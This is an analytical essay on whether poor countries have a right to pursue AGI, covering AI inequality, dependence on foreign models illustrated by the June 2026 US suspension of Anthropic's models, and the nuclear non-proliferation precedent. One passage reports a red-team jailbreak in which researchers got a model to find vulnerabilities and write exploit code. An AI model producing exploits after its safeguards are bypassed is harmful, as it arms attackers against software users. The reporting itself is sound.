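Poor people could also lose out even if AI doesn't take their jobs. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (Lechuga López and Lara, 2026) calls someone economically invisible if the systems that allocate credit, insurance and contracts can't reliably observe or check their identity, transactions, work or risk.

If AI systems came to make most lending decisions, they would tend to favor applicants with verifiable records. A woman who sells vegetables for cash in Lagos might have no company registration, bank statements or credit history. If a lender's system rejected her for that reason, she couldn't build a repayment record, which would make the next refusal more likely. She would gradually lose access to the formal economy, even though her work was as useful as before.

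Lechuga López and Lara describe three possible futures. In the best, everyone has access to expert knowledge and it no longer matters where they live. In the worst, the owners of AGI need neither the labor nor the markets of the Global South, only its land and minerals. Colonial rulers exploited people partly because they needed workers, and workers could at least go on strike, but people whom nobody needs would not have that leverage. The researchers consider an intermediate future most plausible, in which today's inequality slowly gets worse.

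The paper is conceptual and has no new data, but some evidence suggests the problem is real. The World Bank reports that in Bangladesh, an AI system using mobile phone data was worse than traditional methods at finding poor households for cash transfers. However, cheap digital payments and identity systems could give the vegetable seller the records she lacks.

A national AGI project wouldn't help an informal worker get credit, since a Nigerian lender's AI would have no more information about her than an American lender's. Lechuga López and Lara expect rich people in poor countries to stay connected to the AI economy while their compatriots drop out of it. The hypothesis therefore supports bringing informal workers into credit and insurance more than it supports letting their governments build AGI. The worst future is an exception because the problem there is who owns AGI.

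### Digital colonialism

In the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the head of a cyberspace governance institute at Fudan University accuses Western countries of "digital colonialism." The writer argues that a few Western countries control chips, cloud computing and leading models, much as colonial powers controlled trade routes and markets, and that countries renting AI from them will keep paying fees and supplying data and raw materials while the most valuable work stays abroad. The article cites an American program to export complete packages of AI technology, which had attracted 78 applications by July 2026.

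China has an obvious interest in this charge because it offers competing AI products. The article recommends China's open models and an international AI organization that China promotes, but doesn't consider whether dependence on Chinese suppliers would also be colonial. But people with no such interest make similar charges. For example, *The AI governance gaps in developing countries*, a hackathon report, warns of "data colonialism".

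Some facts support the comparison to colonialism. High-income countries have 17 percent of the world's people but, according to the World Bank, 87 percent of notable AI models and 91 percent of venture capital funding. In Kenya in 2023, some workers who labeled data for frontier models earned $1.32 to $2.00 an hour, when the legal minimum was about $1.20. But colonies couldn't choose their ruler, while a Kenyan company can choose between American and Chinese suppliers or run an open-weight model itself. "Dependence" therefore seems more accurate than "colonialism", at least while those choices exist.

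People who urge countries to build their own AI may have something to sell as well. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a summit in Dubai in 2024 that every country needs sovereign AI. As ICTworks' *Sovereign AI* points out, every such project needs the chips that Nvidia sells. (ICTworks is a blog for people who use technology in development work.)

### Falling prices and open models

A country that can't build AGI might still buy it cheaply. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs a dollar today would cost less than a cent in two years. Estimates vary a lot with the test and the level of performance, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier ones from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year.

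Open models spread quickly too. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best ones able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

History is also fairly encouraging. The World Bank estimates that steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40, and computers and the internet 20. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. Some of the countries that gained most from such technologies didn't invent them. Japan and South Korea, for example, grew rich partly by making things with the transistor, an American invention.

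This is strong evidence against premise 2 with respect to income. If an AI system can diagnose malaria correctly, it doesn't matter to the patient that a better system exists elsewhere. But some uses are competitive. A bank that defends itself with last year's AI may lose money to criminals who have this year's, and armies face the same problem. Falling prices therefore do much less to close the gap in power, because the owners of the newest systems stay ahead however cheap the old ones become.

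Cheap access might also not last. Open models fell from 56 percent of newly released notable models in 2020 to about 40 percent in 2025, and Meta, once a leading publisher of open models, has recently moved toward closed ones. A company that owned AGI might make more money by using it to run its own businesses than by selling access to competitors.

A low price per question doesn't help someone without a phone. The median entry-level smartphone in sub-Saharan Africa cost $39 in 2024, or 87 percent of a month's income for the poorest fifth of people, according to ICTworks' *Small Models and Smartphones Beat Sovereign AI GPU Clusters*.

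### Building or adopting

Most development economists who write about AI think poor countries should concentrate on using it. In *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (Center for Global Development), Grigorian (2026) points to high public debt, which leaves governments little to spend on AI industries. Businesses could still use AI productively if governments improved the conditions for them. Policy Magazine's *AI and the Global Majority* reports a similar view from the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who expects the real gains to come from adoption.

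Adoption can go badly, though. An AI adviser for small businesses in Kenya helped owners who were already doing well but lowered the performance of those who weren't, because the weaker owners more often followed generic advice that didn't suit them. In Nigeria, a medical AI system trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. Because of problems like these, the World Bank advises countries to adapt AI to local conditions as well as adopt it.

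The Bank's slogan is "adopt and adapt, then advance", and the last step makes this advice hard to use in defence of a ban. Malaysia spent decades assembling and testing other companies' chips before a Malaysian firm launched an advanced AI chip of its own design in 2025. A country might similarly spend 20 years adapting foreign models before it was ready to build its own. A permanent ban on AGI research would then prevent it from taking the last step.

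### How to spend $500 million

Imagine a lower-middle-income country with 5 million schoolchildren and $500 million to spend on AI.

A country with $500 million could train a large model, one that would have been impressive three years ago. OpenAI's GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, according to ICTworks' *We Must Help Countries Resist the Sovereign Generative AI Trap*, and Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. But Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and $500 million would last less than five days at that rate. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since some of Anthropic's spending goes to serving customers and a dollar buys more computing than it used to. Even so, the country would probably end up with a weaker model than those it could download for free, though it would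 gain experienced engineers and full control of the model.

It could buy computing power instead. A one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If a small one costs the same per megawatt, $500 million would pay for about 12 megawatts and five years of operation. Five neighboring countries that each spent $500 million could share about 59 megawatts. They could run open-weight models for hospitals and ministries, adapt them to local languages and give researchers somewhere to test ideas. The World Bank favors this combination of open models and shared regional computing. This approach would reduce the countries' dependence on foreign cloud companies, but not on foreign chips.

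Finally, the country could spend the money on adoption. In Ghana, an AI tutor called Rori teaches mathematics by text message on basic phones. Two half-hour sessions a week for eight months produced nearly a year's worth of extra learning for about $5 per student. Five years of this for every child would cost $125 million. Another $195 million would buy 5 million smartphones at $39 each, which families could also use for medical and farming advice. That would leave $180 million for school electricity, internet connections, teacher training and tests of whether the spending worked.

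The results in Ghana might not hold across a whole country. In sub-Saharan Africa, 89 percent of 10-year-olds can't read and understand a simple text, so a tutor that sends text messages would be useless to many of them. But even if the benefit were only a quarter as large, adoption would almost certainly improve people's lives more than the training run. A sensible government might spend most of the money on adoption and a smaller amount on shared computing, as some protection in case foreign companies raised their prices. None of these options would bring it close to military equality with a state that owned AGI.

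### How much a ban would add

Most of today's inequality in AI arose while almost every country was legally free to build whatever it could afford, so a ban on AGI research would have little to do with it. The International Monetary Fund scores countries' preparedness for AI on infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. *AI Preparedness Index Shows Global South Is Not Ready* (Vota, 2026) reports average scores of 0.68 for advanced economies, 0.46 for emerging markets and 0.32 for low-income countries. A promise by every government never to restrict AGI research would not change Rwanda's schools, power lines or budget.

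Ownership would also stay unequal without a ban, because AGI would most likely belong to the shareholders of a few American and Chinese companies. A ban would mainly affect countries that might otherwise build AGI within a decade or two, such as India and perhaps Brazil or Indonesia. There are only a few of them, but India alone has more than 1.4 billion people, so the loss would not be small. These countries would lose a chance to own AGI and tax its profits. They would probably lose even more in power, since buying AI from a foreign state doesn't make a government that state's equal.

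Enforcing a ban could harm poor countries more than the ban itself. If exporters withheld chips, hospitals would have less computing power to run existing models. If a treaty also forbade companies to publish the weights of dangerous models, it would remove the free competitors that the World Bank credits with keeping down the prices of closed models. Keeping AI from terrorists may require such a rule, but the people who most need cheap AI would then bear much of the burden of protecting everyone.

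Premise 4 doesn't depend on how large the effect is. A law that forbade poor people to own yachts would barely affect them, but they could reasonably call it unjust. States that reserved AGI for themselves would likewise be responsible for whatever they added to the gap, even if poverty caused most of it. They would need a reason for the restriction that applied to other states and not to themselves. A halt that bound every state wouldn't create this inequality, though it would delay any cures and growth that AGI might have brought to poor countries.

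## Dependence on access that another government can withdraw

Even if poor countries could afford as much foreign AI as they wanted, foreign governments and companies could still cut off their access. Some people see this as a reason for a country to build its own AGI, however good imported AI is.

### Living by permission

Here, a country depends on a supplier if it has something important only by the supplier's permission and couldn't replace it at a reasonable cost. Dependence is different from poverty, and ordinary trade doesn't always create dependence. Qatar was one of the richest countries in the world in June 2017, when Saudi Arabia closed the border across which about 40 percent of Qatar's food arrived. Qatar soon found other suppliers, including Turkey and Iran, so it had used the Saudi route without depending on Saudi Arabia in this sense.

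Republican political philosophy (no relation to the American party) explains what might be wrong with depending on a generous supplier. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. He calls being under such a power domination, so freedom in his sense is non-domination. A slave with a gentle master is still dominated, because her master could give a cruel order tomorrow and she has to keep him in a good mood today. Pettit objects that the more familiar view, on which people are free as long as nobody interferes with them, would count her as free.

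A government can have power over its citizens, such as the power to tax them, without dominating them if they can challenge its decisions in court and vote it out. The American political theorist Frank Lovett argues that domination gets worse as the relationship becomes harder to leave. A government that can switch off another country's AI therefore dominates that country to the extent that people there cannot hold it to account and would find the AI expensive to replace.

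International law gives states no general claim to buy from a foreign supplier, but a refusal to sell can still be interference on Pettit's account. He gives the case of a pharmacist who refuses for no good reason to sell an urgently needed medicine. A hospital that has organized its diagnoses around a foreign model is in much the same position as the pharmacist's customer, though a company that uses the model to write advertisements is not.

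### The order of June 12, 2026

The clearest case so far began in early April 2026, when Anthropic gave roughly 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview through a security program. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic kept it from the public because attackers could use it too. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that the program was admitting about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries.

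Anthropic didn't list the countries, but NDTV's *India Among 15 Countries Granted Access To Anthropic's Powerful 'Mythos' AI* (2026) names India, citing a source. According to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026), the program had no Indian members at first, and the software industry association Nasscom reportedly wrote to Anthropic to argue that Indian companies maintain code used worldwide. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect is a sensible way to ration a dangerous tool, but it would have made Rwanda's electricity supplier an unlikely choice, because the country has only about 14 million people.

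On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners.

Three days later, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls this the first known time the US has used export controls on a specific frontier model.

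The government cited national security. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details, but that the company understood the problem to be a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials feared that hostile actors could do the same, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

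Anthropic had three main objections. In tests described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it found that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same code. It also argued that no company can make a model impossible to jailbreak, so the same standard would stop almost every new release in the industry. Finally, it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to do so under a statute, through a fair and transparent process. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing the problem down. But if its tests were right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could already get from a Chinese model.

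### Who got access back

Americans regained access first, when Washington let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies on June 26. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the department could reimpose the restrictions.

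Foreign institutions waited much longer for Mythos 5. In late May, before Mythos 5 came out, Anthropic proposed giving the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), the agency had Mythos 5 by September 10 but couldn't use the newer Mythos 5.1. Months of argument over the terms, some of it before the order, contributed to the delay.

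Reports conflict on when India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model. On June 7, The Indian Express' *Project Glasswing* (2026) listed CERT-In among several public bodies believed to have Mythos already. But on July 13 the country's top IT official, S. Krishnan, said that access was still under negotiation and that American export restrictions were a hurdle, according to IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). In the fall, The Indian Express' *Centre's key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* reported that CERT-In had only recently received it. The June listing may have reflected an offer rather than working access. CERT-In seems to have spent the summer without a model that India's government considered a priority, even though India was Anthropic's second-largest market by industry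 estimates.

### Reactions in India and Africa

The order revived a debate in India about relying on foreign AI. Nandan Nilekani, a founder of the software company Infosys, wants India to lead the world in using AI and leave building frontier models to others. Vivek Raghavan of Sarvam AI, which trains Indian models, had warned of "technological colonisation". According to Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026), the order lent weight to Raghavan's warning. Within two days, people were proposing a $5 billion annual fund for Indian AI, according to Stan's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (2026).

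The Indian Express opinion article *Anthropic blackout* accepts that Nilekani's strategy may be efficient and still leave the country exposed. But it argues against building everything at home, because most uses of AI carry no strategic risk. It recommends identifying which dependencies are dangerous and spending money on those.

In Senegal, Mohamet's *Fable 5 et Mythos 5* (2026) called the order a signal that Africa could no longer ignore. TechCentral's *The US just showed it can switch off our AI* describes Dewald van Staden, a South African entrepreneur who ran 275 software agents for corporate clients. He deployed new ones on Fable 5 that Friday and found on Sunday that all his agents had stopped. Van Staden compares the order to rich countries' hoarding of vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic. The comparison isn't very good, because South Africans' loss of access to Fable 5 didn't give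 anyone in America more of it, and Anthropic's older models kept working. A business like his could have switched to one of those if it had prepared to.

### How much the case proves

The suspension did little lasting damage. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so hardly anyone relied on it yet, and it returned in under three weeks. The order also was not aimed at developing countries. It affected Germany as much as Ghana, and in practice Americans as well.

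Americans had better ways to respond, though. They could vote, lobby Congress and sue in American courts, and their organizations regained access to Mythos 5 first. The EU could at least negotiate as a bloc. The Atlantic Council's *When the plug gets pulled* observes that African governments learned of the order from the news and have almost no AI infrastructure of their own to fall back on or bargain with.

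For a republican, the small amount of damage isn't reassuring, because the objection is to the power itself, however rarely it is used. Washington ended access for the whole world without consulting anyone abroad, foreign users had no way to appeal, and it kept the power to do so again. According to Mint's *Why America's AI policy mustn't be opaque*, the promises that persuaded Washington to relent are still largely unknown.

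The best defense of the order is that somebody needs the power to suspend a model. If a new model could help criminals shut down hospitals, a government would be reckless to consult 190 others before acting. But that power can still be accountable. A government could suspend a model at once, then publish its reasons and let users challenge them before an independent body. The suspension could lapse after 30 days unless that body agreed to extend it. The statute Anthropic wants might do some of this, but it would do little for foreign users, such as a hospital in Nairobi, unless they could bring a challenge too.

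Letting the company decide instead of Washington would not help either. Anthropic had already chosen who could use Mythos Preview before the government intervened. It may well have chosen wisely, but Kenyans have no more control over its board than over the US Commerce Department.

### Infrastructure, capability and regulation

"Sovereign AI" can refer to control over infrastructure, capability and regulation. Infrastructure means chips, data centers, electricity and networks. Capability means models, and people who can build, adapt and test them. Regulation means AI laws that a government can enforce in its own territory.

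In June, India had a data protection law, but such a law can't stop a foreign government from withdrawing a model. Indian customers could also run Anthropic's models in Amazon data centers inside India, as Lakshmi (2026) describes in *Explained*. Local hosting didn't help either, because American export rules generally apply to the technology and the company wherever the servers are. A government that makes foreign companies host their models locally may get faster service and more control over its data, but the company's home government can still order the company to shut the model off.

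To be safe from an order like the one of June 12, a country needs both a model that nobody can recall and the hardware to run it.

### Open-weight models as insurance

The cheapest protection is a model whose weights the country has already downloaded. A foreign government can stop the publisher from releasing the next version, but it can't remove the current one from a ministry's computers. In *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa's Artificial Intelligence Floor*, Vota (2026) recommends small open models for this reason and doesn't think African countries can realistically own frontier training this decade.

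Open weights protect only those who arrange to use them before access is withdrawn. During the June suspension, the startup Lindy moved all its Claude traffic to the Chinese company DeepSeek, but a bank or hospital can't do that over a weekend. Financial Express' *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* notes that changing models requires performance tests, retraining and regulatory certification. A sensible hospital would do this work in advance and practice the switch once a year.

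CERT-In similarly set up a closed environment where it used other models to look for software flaws while it waited for Mythos. Krishnan estimated that these models were 60 to 70 percent as capable as Mythos. If that means they find about two-thirds of the flaws, using them is far better than nothing, but an attacker with a stronger model needs only one of the flaws they miss.

The protection a downloaded model offers also weakens over time as newer models surpass it, unless somebody keeps publishing new ones to download. This is a serious weakness in competitive uses such as cybersecurity. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards.

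### Regional computing and national models

The largest open models need dozens of accelerators, which many governments can't afford alone. African states have agreed in principle to share computing power. In April 2025, fifty-four of them endorsed a declaration that made it a continental priority. The Atlantic Council thinks such capacity could take five to ten years to build, however. Foreign governments could refuse to sell the chips, but would struggle to take back any already delivered.

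A shared data center reduces dependence on another government but does not end it. If the center were in Kenya, the Kenyan government could cut off Uganda's access during a dispute. The owners could reduce this risk by spreading the machines over several countries and agreeing in advance how to divide computing time.

A national model gives a country the most control over capability but costs the most. India has gone further than most developing countries. Its government launched four foundation models (general-purpose models that others can adapt) at a summit in early 2026 and wants a much larger budget for the next phase, according to Das and Aryan's *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* (2026). The national AI mission has also increased the number of available GPUs from roughly 10,000 to about 40,000.

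These efforts aren't close to replacing Fable 5. In Financial Express' *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate*, Paras Chopra, founder of the Indian AI laboratory Lossfunk, calls building such a model "a compute and funding game," and other experts put the necessary investment in the tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic spent nearly twice the proposed fund's annual $5 billion on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026.

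A national model can be useful without being at the frontier. Mint's *India's quest for sovereign AI is off to a splendid start* argues that India doesn't need its own Claude, only tools for government that are trained on Indian data, run on Indian soil and can't be disabled from abroad. Chile's national AI center leads Latam-GPT, a joint project to build a model that answers questions about Latin America better than U.S. models do. Singapore's SEA-LION models are designed for Southeast Asian languages and built on open weights from companies such as Google and Alibaba, which is much cheaper than training from scratch. Such projects also train engineers who can check foreign models for hidden faults, and a country that runs downloaded models needs those engineers anyway.

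### Several suppliers or a firmer promise

South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, says the country won't choose between American and Chinese AI (Whitehead 2026, *South Africa Will Not Pick a Side Between US and Chinese AI Stacks*). The Atlantic Council is skeptical of turning to China, because a country would still depend on foreigners and because Chinese models have their own problems, such as content controls that suit the Chinese state.

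This seems too pessimistic about keeping both suppliers. Domination depends on how hard it is to leave, and a customer who can switch to a rival is much harder to bully. Having two suppliers therefore protects a country in a quarrel with one of them. If Washington and Beijing each had a 10 percent chance of cutting South Africa off in a given year, and decided independently, the chance of losing both that year would be 1 percent. But if they agreed to keep AGI to themselves, their decisions wouldn't be independent, and having two suppliers would offer very little protection.

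Contracts offer even weaker protection, because Anthropic would have to obey an American export order even if it had promised a ministry uninterrupted service. The ministry might at best get some money back. Only the US government's own promise would bind it. Nikhil Narendran, an Indian lawyer quoted by Financial Express, wants India to seek the same treatment as American allies, or at least a transparent framework for trusted partners. Such an agreement could require notice, published reasons and a period in which hospitals and power companies kept their access. However, the US government would almost certainly insist on an exception for national security, which was the ground for the June order.

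Special status for India would also leave Rwanda's access unchanged. The think tank Chatham House expects talk of a "trusted partners" scheme at the G7, a group of rich democracies, to increase fears of a gap between countries with access and those without (*The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

For most developing countries, the best protection for the money is probably a tested open-weight model on hardware that they or their neighbors own, with commercial access to better models from more than one country. If they lost access to the better models, they could still keep essential services running.

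### Adequate capability or AGI

Dependence could support a right to pursue AGI by the following argument:

1. No people should have to rely on another government's permission for things its basic institutions need.
2. If AGI becomes one of those things, countries without their own will have to rely on the permission of those that have it.
3. A country can avoid this only by building AGI itself.
4. Therefore every country has a right to pursue AGI.

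Premise 1 is attractive, and the events of June 2026 made premise 2 easier to believe, but premise 3 is weak. To avoid depending on foreign suppliers, a country needs reliable AI under its own control, though it needn't be as capable as theirs. It needs to be good enough to keep hospitals, payments and tax offices running if every foreign supplier stopped service tomorrow. For nearly all civilian purposes, models well short of AGI could do that.

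National AGI projects would also do little to end domination. If India built AGI, Indians would no longer need Washington's permission to use it, but India would probably still need foreign chips, and Nepal and Bhutan might need New Delhi's permission. Most countries are too small or too poor ever to build AGI, so a right to try would leave them as dependent as before.

The argument for adequate capability has a gap, though, because in security what counts as adequate depends on what opponents have. Anthropic engineers reportedly help the US National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. A country that such an agency might target can't defend itself properly with a model two generations older. If AGI gave its owner a decisive advantage in war and espionage, defense might require AGI, and the right to adequate capability would then become a right to AGI.

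Even then, nobody would need AGI to defend against AGI if no state had it, or if its owners couldn't use it without other countries' agreement. Either arrangement would be better than building more AGIs if governments could make it work, since every new project might also endanger people elsewhere. But if a few states rejected both and kept AGI for themselves, they could hardly tell the others that an older model was adequate.

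Dependence therefore primarily supports a right to adequate capability. It supports a right to pursue AGI only if the states that have AGI refuse to limit or share control of it. The right to adequate capability is stronger than a bare liberty because it also restricts what frontier states may do. A state that forbids others to build AGI removes their last way of escaping its power over them, even if few could have used it. It can't then fairly deny them the chips and open models they need to run their own hospitals. If it must withhold particular weights because terrorists could use them, it owes those countries some other access that it can't withdraw at will.

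## When rules may treat states unequally: the nuclear precedent

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is the main precedent for restricting a dangerous technology to a few states. It lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other member. After more than half a century, there is plenty of evidence about whether such a rule works and whether the excluded countries think it is fair.

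### The bargain

The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, provides the full text in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. In Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. In Article II, the other members promise not to make or acquire them. Article III requires the other members, but not the nuclear-weapon states, to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that none of their nuclear material goes into weapons.

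The states without weapons got two promises in return. Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" of all parties to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination". Under the same article, parties with the technology should help the others, with due regard for developing areas. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. According to *India and the NPT* (Weiss 2010), no treaty would have emerged without both promises.

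Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only nuclear-weapon states may keep nuclear weapons, and Article IX defines these as states that had built and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. China was the last of the five to test a device, in 1964. India first tested one in 1974, so it could join only by renouncing weapons. It had little hope of changing the date, because any amendment needs the votes of all five nuclear-weapon states. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Members may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten their supreme interests, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

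### The charge of unfairness

India's complaint is older than the treaty. In a 1954 speech published by the Permanent Mission of India to the UN, Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru argued that atomic power mattered far more to a country short of energy, such as India, than to France or the United States.

Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's atomic program, argued for nuclear power on development grounds at a UN conference in Geneva in August 1955. According to *India's Power* (1955), a report in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, he calculated that India's rivers could supply only about a seventh of the energy that Indians got from burning cattle dung. Doubling coal production would raise total energy consumption by only about 20 percent. But India's uranium and thorium were equivalent to 600 billion tons of coal, more than 15 times its known coal reserves. Poor countries now make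 a similar case for access to AI.

At the 1956 conference that drafted the IAEA's statute, Bhabha warned of a world divided into atomic "haves" and "have-nots" and dominated by the new agency. India opposed an American plan to let the agency limit how much plutonium each country could keep, and the conference let countries keep all of it.

The Indian government explained its objection more fully in a 1960 note to Washington, now in the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents. India argued that inspections would apply only to countries that asked the agency for help, which were the less industrialized ones, while the advanced countries would escape control altogether. Countries that had recently freed themselves from colonial rule would naturally fear losing their independence again. India added that controls wouldn't stop a determined country with the necessary skills,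 because it would pay more to make its own materials. It offered to support any effective system that applied to everyone.

This was a good argument, but Bhabha had mixed motives for making it. Weiss reports that Bhabha told a colleague India must first have the capability and only then talk of Gandhi and nonviolence. In 1960 he assured Nehru that he could build a bomb in about a year. Other governments therefore had some reason to worry about what India would do if it were treated equally.

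When negotiations on the NPT began in 1965, the Indian delegate, V. C. Trivedi, compared the nuclear powers to a 17th-century emperor who banned drinking while being a drunkard himself. The best-known version of the charge came three decades later from Singh (1998), in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. Jaswant Singh was a senior adviser to India's prime minister, and he was defending the five nuclear tests that India had carried out that May. His argument goes roughly as follows:

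1. All states have an equal and legitimate claim to security.
2. The five nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons because they think the weapons make them safer.
3. If they are right, forbidding India to have such weapons denies it equal security.
4. If they are wrong, they should give up their own.
5. Therefore the only fair choices are disarmament for everyone or equal security for everyone.

Singh adds that most countries without nuclear weapons have a nuclear power to protect them. Japan and South Korea, for example, rely on the United States. Only Africa and southern Asia were left out, and he calls these different standards "a sort of international nuclear apartheid".

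The comparison with apartheid is only partly fair. Black South Africans never agreed to apartheid and couldn't opt out of it, whereas states chose to join the NPT and may leave. But apartheid put people in a category they couldn't change, and the treaty's cut-off date does the same to countries.

The weakest part of Singh's argument is the inference that equal security requires equal weapons. A bomb can make its owner safer while making everyone else less safe, so the five recognized nuclear powers could be right that their weapons protect them and still have good reason to stop others from getting them. Pakistan carried out its own tests about two weeks after India's, which Singh calls predictable. He would reply that Pakistan already had the bomb, with Chinese help, and that the tests only revealed it. The objection also applies to the five, whose weapons endanger other countries too.

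The Indian government has a similar worry about AI. Xavier's *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order* describes a concern in New Delhi that others are using new technologies to freeze the geopolitical order. He thinks a grand bargain between the United States and China on technology would be New Delhi's "worst nightmare". An AGI treaty that allowed only those two countries to continue their research would be such a bargain.

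### Whether fewer nuclear states made everyone safer

Defenders of the NPT argue that it made almost everyone safer, including the states that gave up the option of a bomb. They can point out that Ireland, a country without nuclear weapons, was the first to campaign for such a treaty. Ireland began sponsoring UN resolutions on the subject in 1958, arguing that more nuclear states would increase tension and make disarmament harder. The General Assembly unanimously approved an Irish resolution in 1961.

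Argentina and Brazil show how a country can benefit from accepting a restriction. Both had secret nuclear programs in the 1970s and 1980s. Each would have been worse off if both had built bombs than if neither had, but neither wanted to stop alone. In 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's facilities, and both later joined the NPT. Brazil gave up the chance to build a bomb, but it was safer because Argentina did too. That benefit didn't depend on generosity from the five nuclear-weapon states.

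In the 1960s, some people predicted 25 to 30 nuclear states within 20 years. There are nine today. Nine states make 36 pairs that could fight a nuclear war, while 30 would make 435. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped limit the spread, but so did the expense of bombs and American protection, which reassured countries such as Japan. *Memo from New York* (2026), published by the Vienna think tank VCDNP, summarizes Sanaa Alvira's argument that even India benefits from the treaty, because it puts some pressure on China to limit its arsenal.

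This defense explains why Nigeria shouldn't have a bomb, but not why France should. The usual answer is that the five nuclear-weapon states would never have accepted a treaty that disarmed them, and that an unequal treaty was better than none. The philosopher G. A. Cohen illustrated what is odd about this kind of reasoning with a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, that he won't return this child unless the parents pay, and that they should therefore pay. A friend of the parents could sensibly advise them to pay for the same reasons. The kidnapper can't use the argument to justify himself, because he is the one refusing to return the child. An Irish diplomat could similarly defend the NPT as the best treaty available, but an American diplomat would have to explain why the United States wouldn't accept a better one.

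### How far Articles IV and VI were honored

The United States began sharing nuclear technology after President Eisenhower announced the Atoms for Peace program in December 1953. It provided research reactors to dozens of countries, and more than a thousand Indian scientists took part in American nuclear research projects between 1955 and 1974. India made its first nuclear explosive with plutonium from a Canadian reactor that used American heavy water. Canada and the United States had supplied the reactor and heavy water for peaceful use only.

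Nuclear suppliers became much stricter. A 1978 American law ended nuclear exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state that didn't open all its nuclear facilities to inspection, and the main supplier countries adopted the same rule in the early 1990s. They also restricted trade in the technology for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium, which can produce fuel for either a power station or a bomb. India and several other countries without recognized nuclear status called these restrictions a violation of Article IV.

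In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its inspection rule. India kept its weapons and stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet gained access to the nuclear trade that other countries had to renounce weapons to get. This exemption is hard to reconcile with the treaty's promise, in Article IV, of no discrimination. Article IV has worked tolerably well for ordinary reactors but poorly for the most sensitive technology.

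The record on disarmament is also mixed. The world had roughly 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s. By January 2025 it had 12,241, 90 percent of them held by the United States and Russia, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). But New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and some nuclear states are now expanding theirs.

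States without nuclear weapons also have less influence than they once had. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, and the nuclear-weapon states promised "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals. The next year, the International Court of Justice unanimously held that states must conclude disarmament talks as well as pursue them. Neither the promise nor the opinion included a deadline. Singh complained that the extension had made an unequal arrangement permanent, and it certainly removed the best opportunity for states without nuclear weapons to threaten not to renew the treaty. *Broken Promises on Disarmament* (2026), from the British think tank BASIC, describes the duty to disarm as "fraying".

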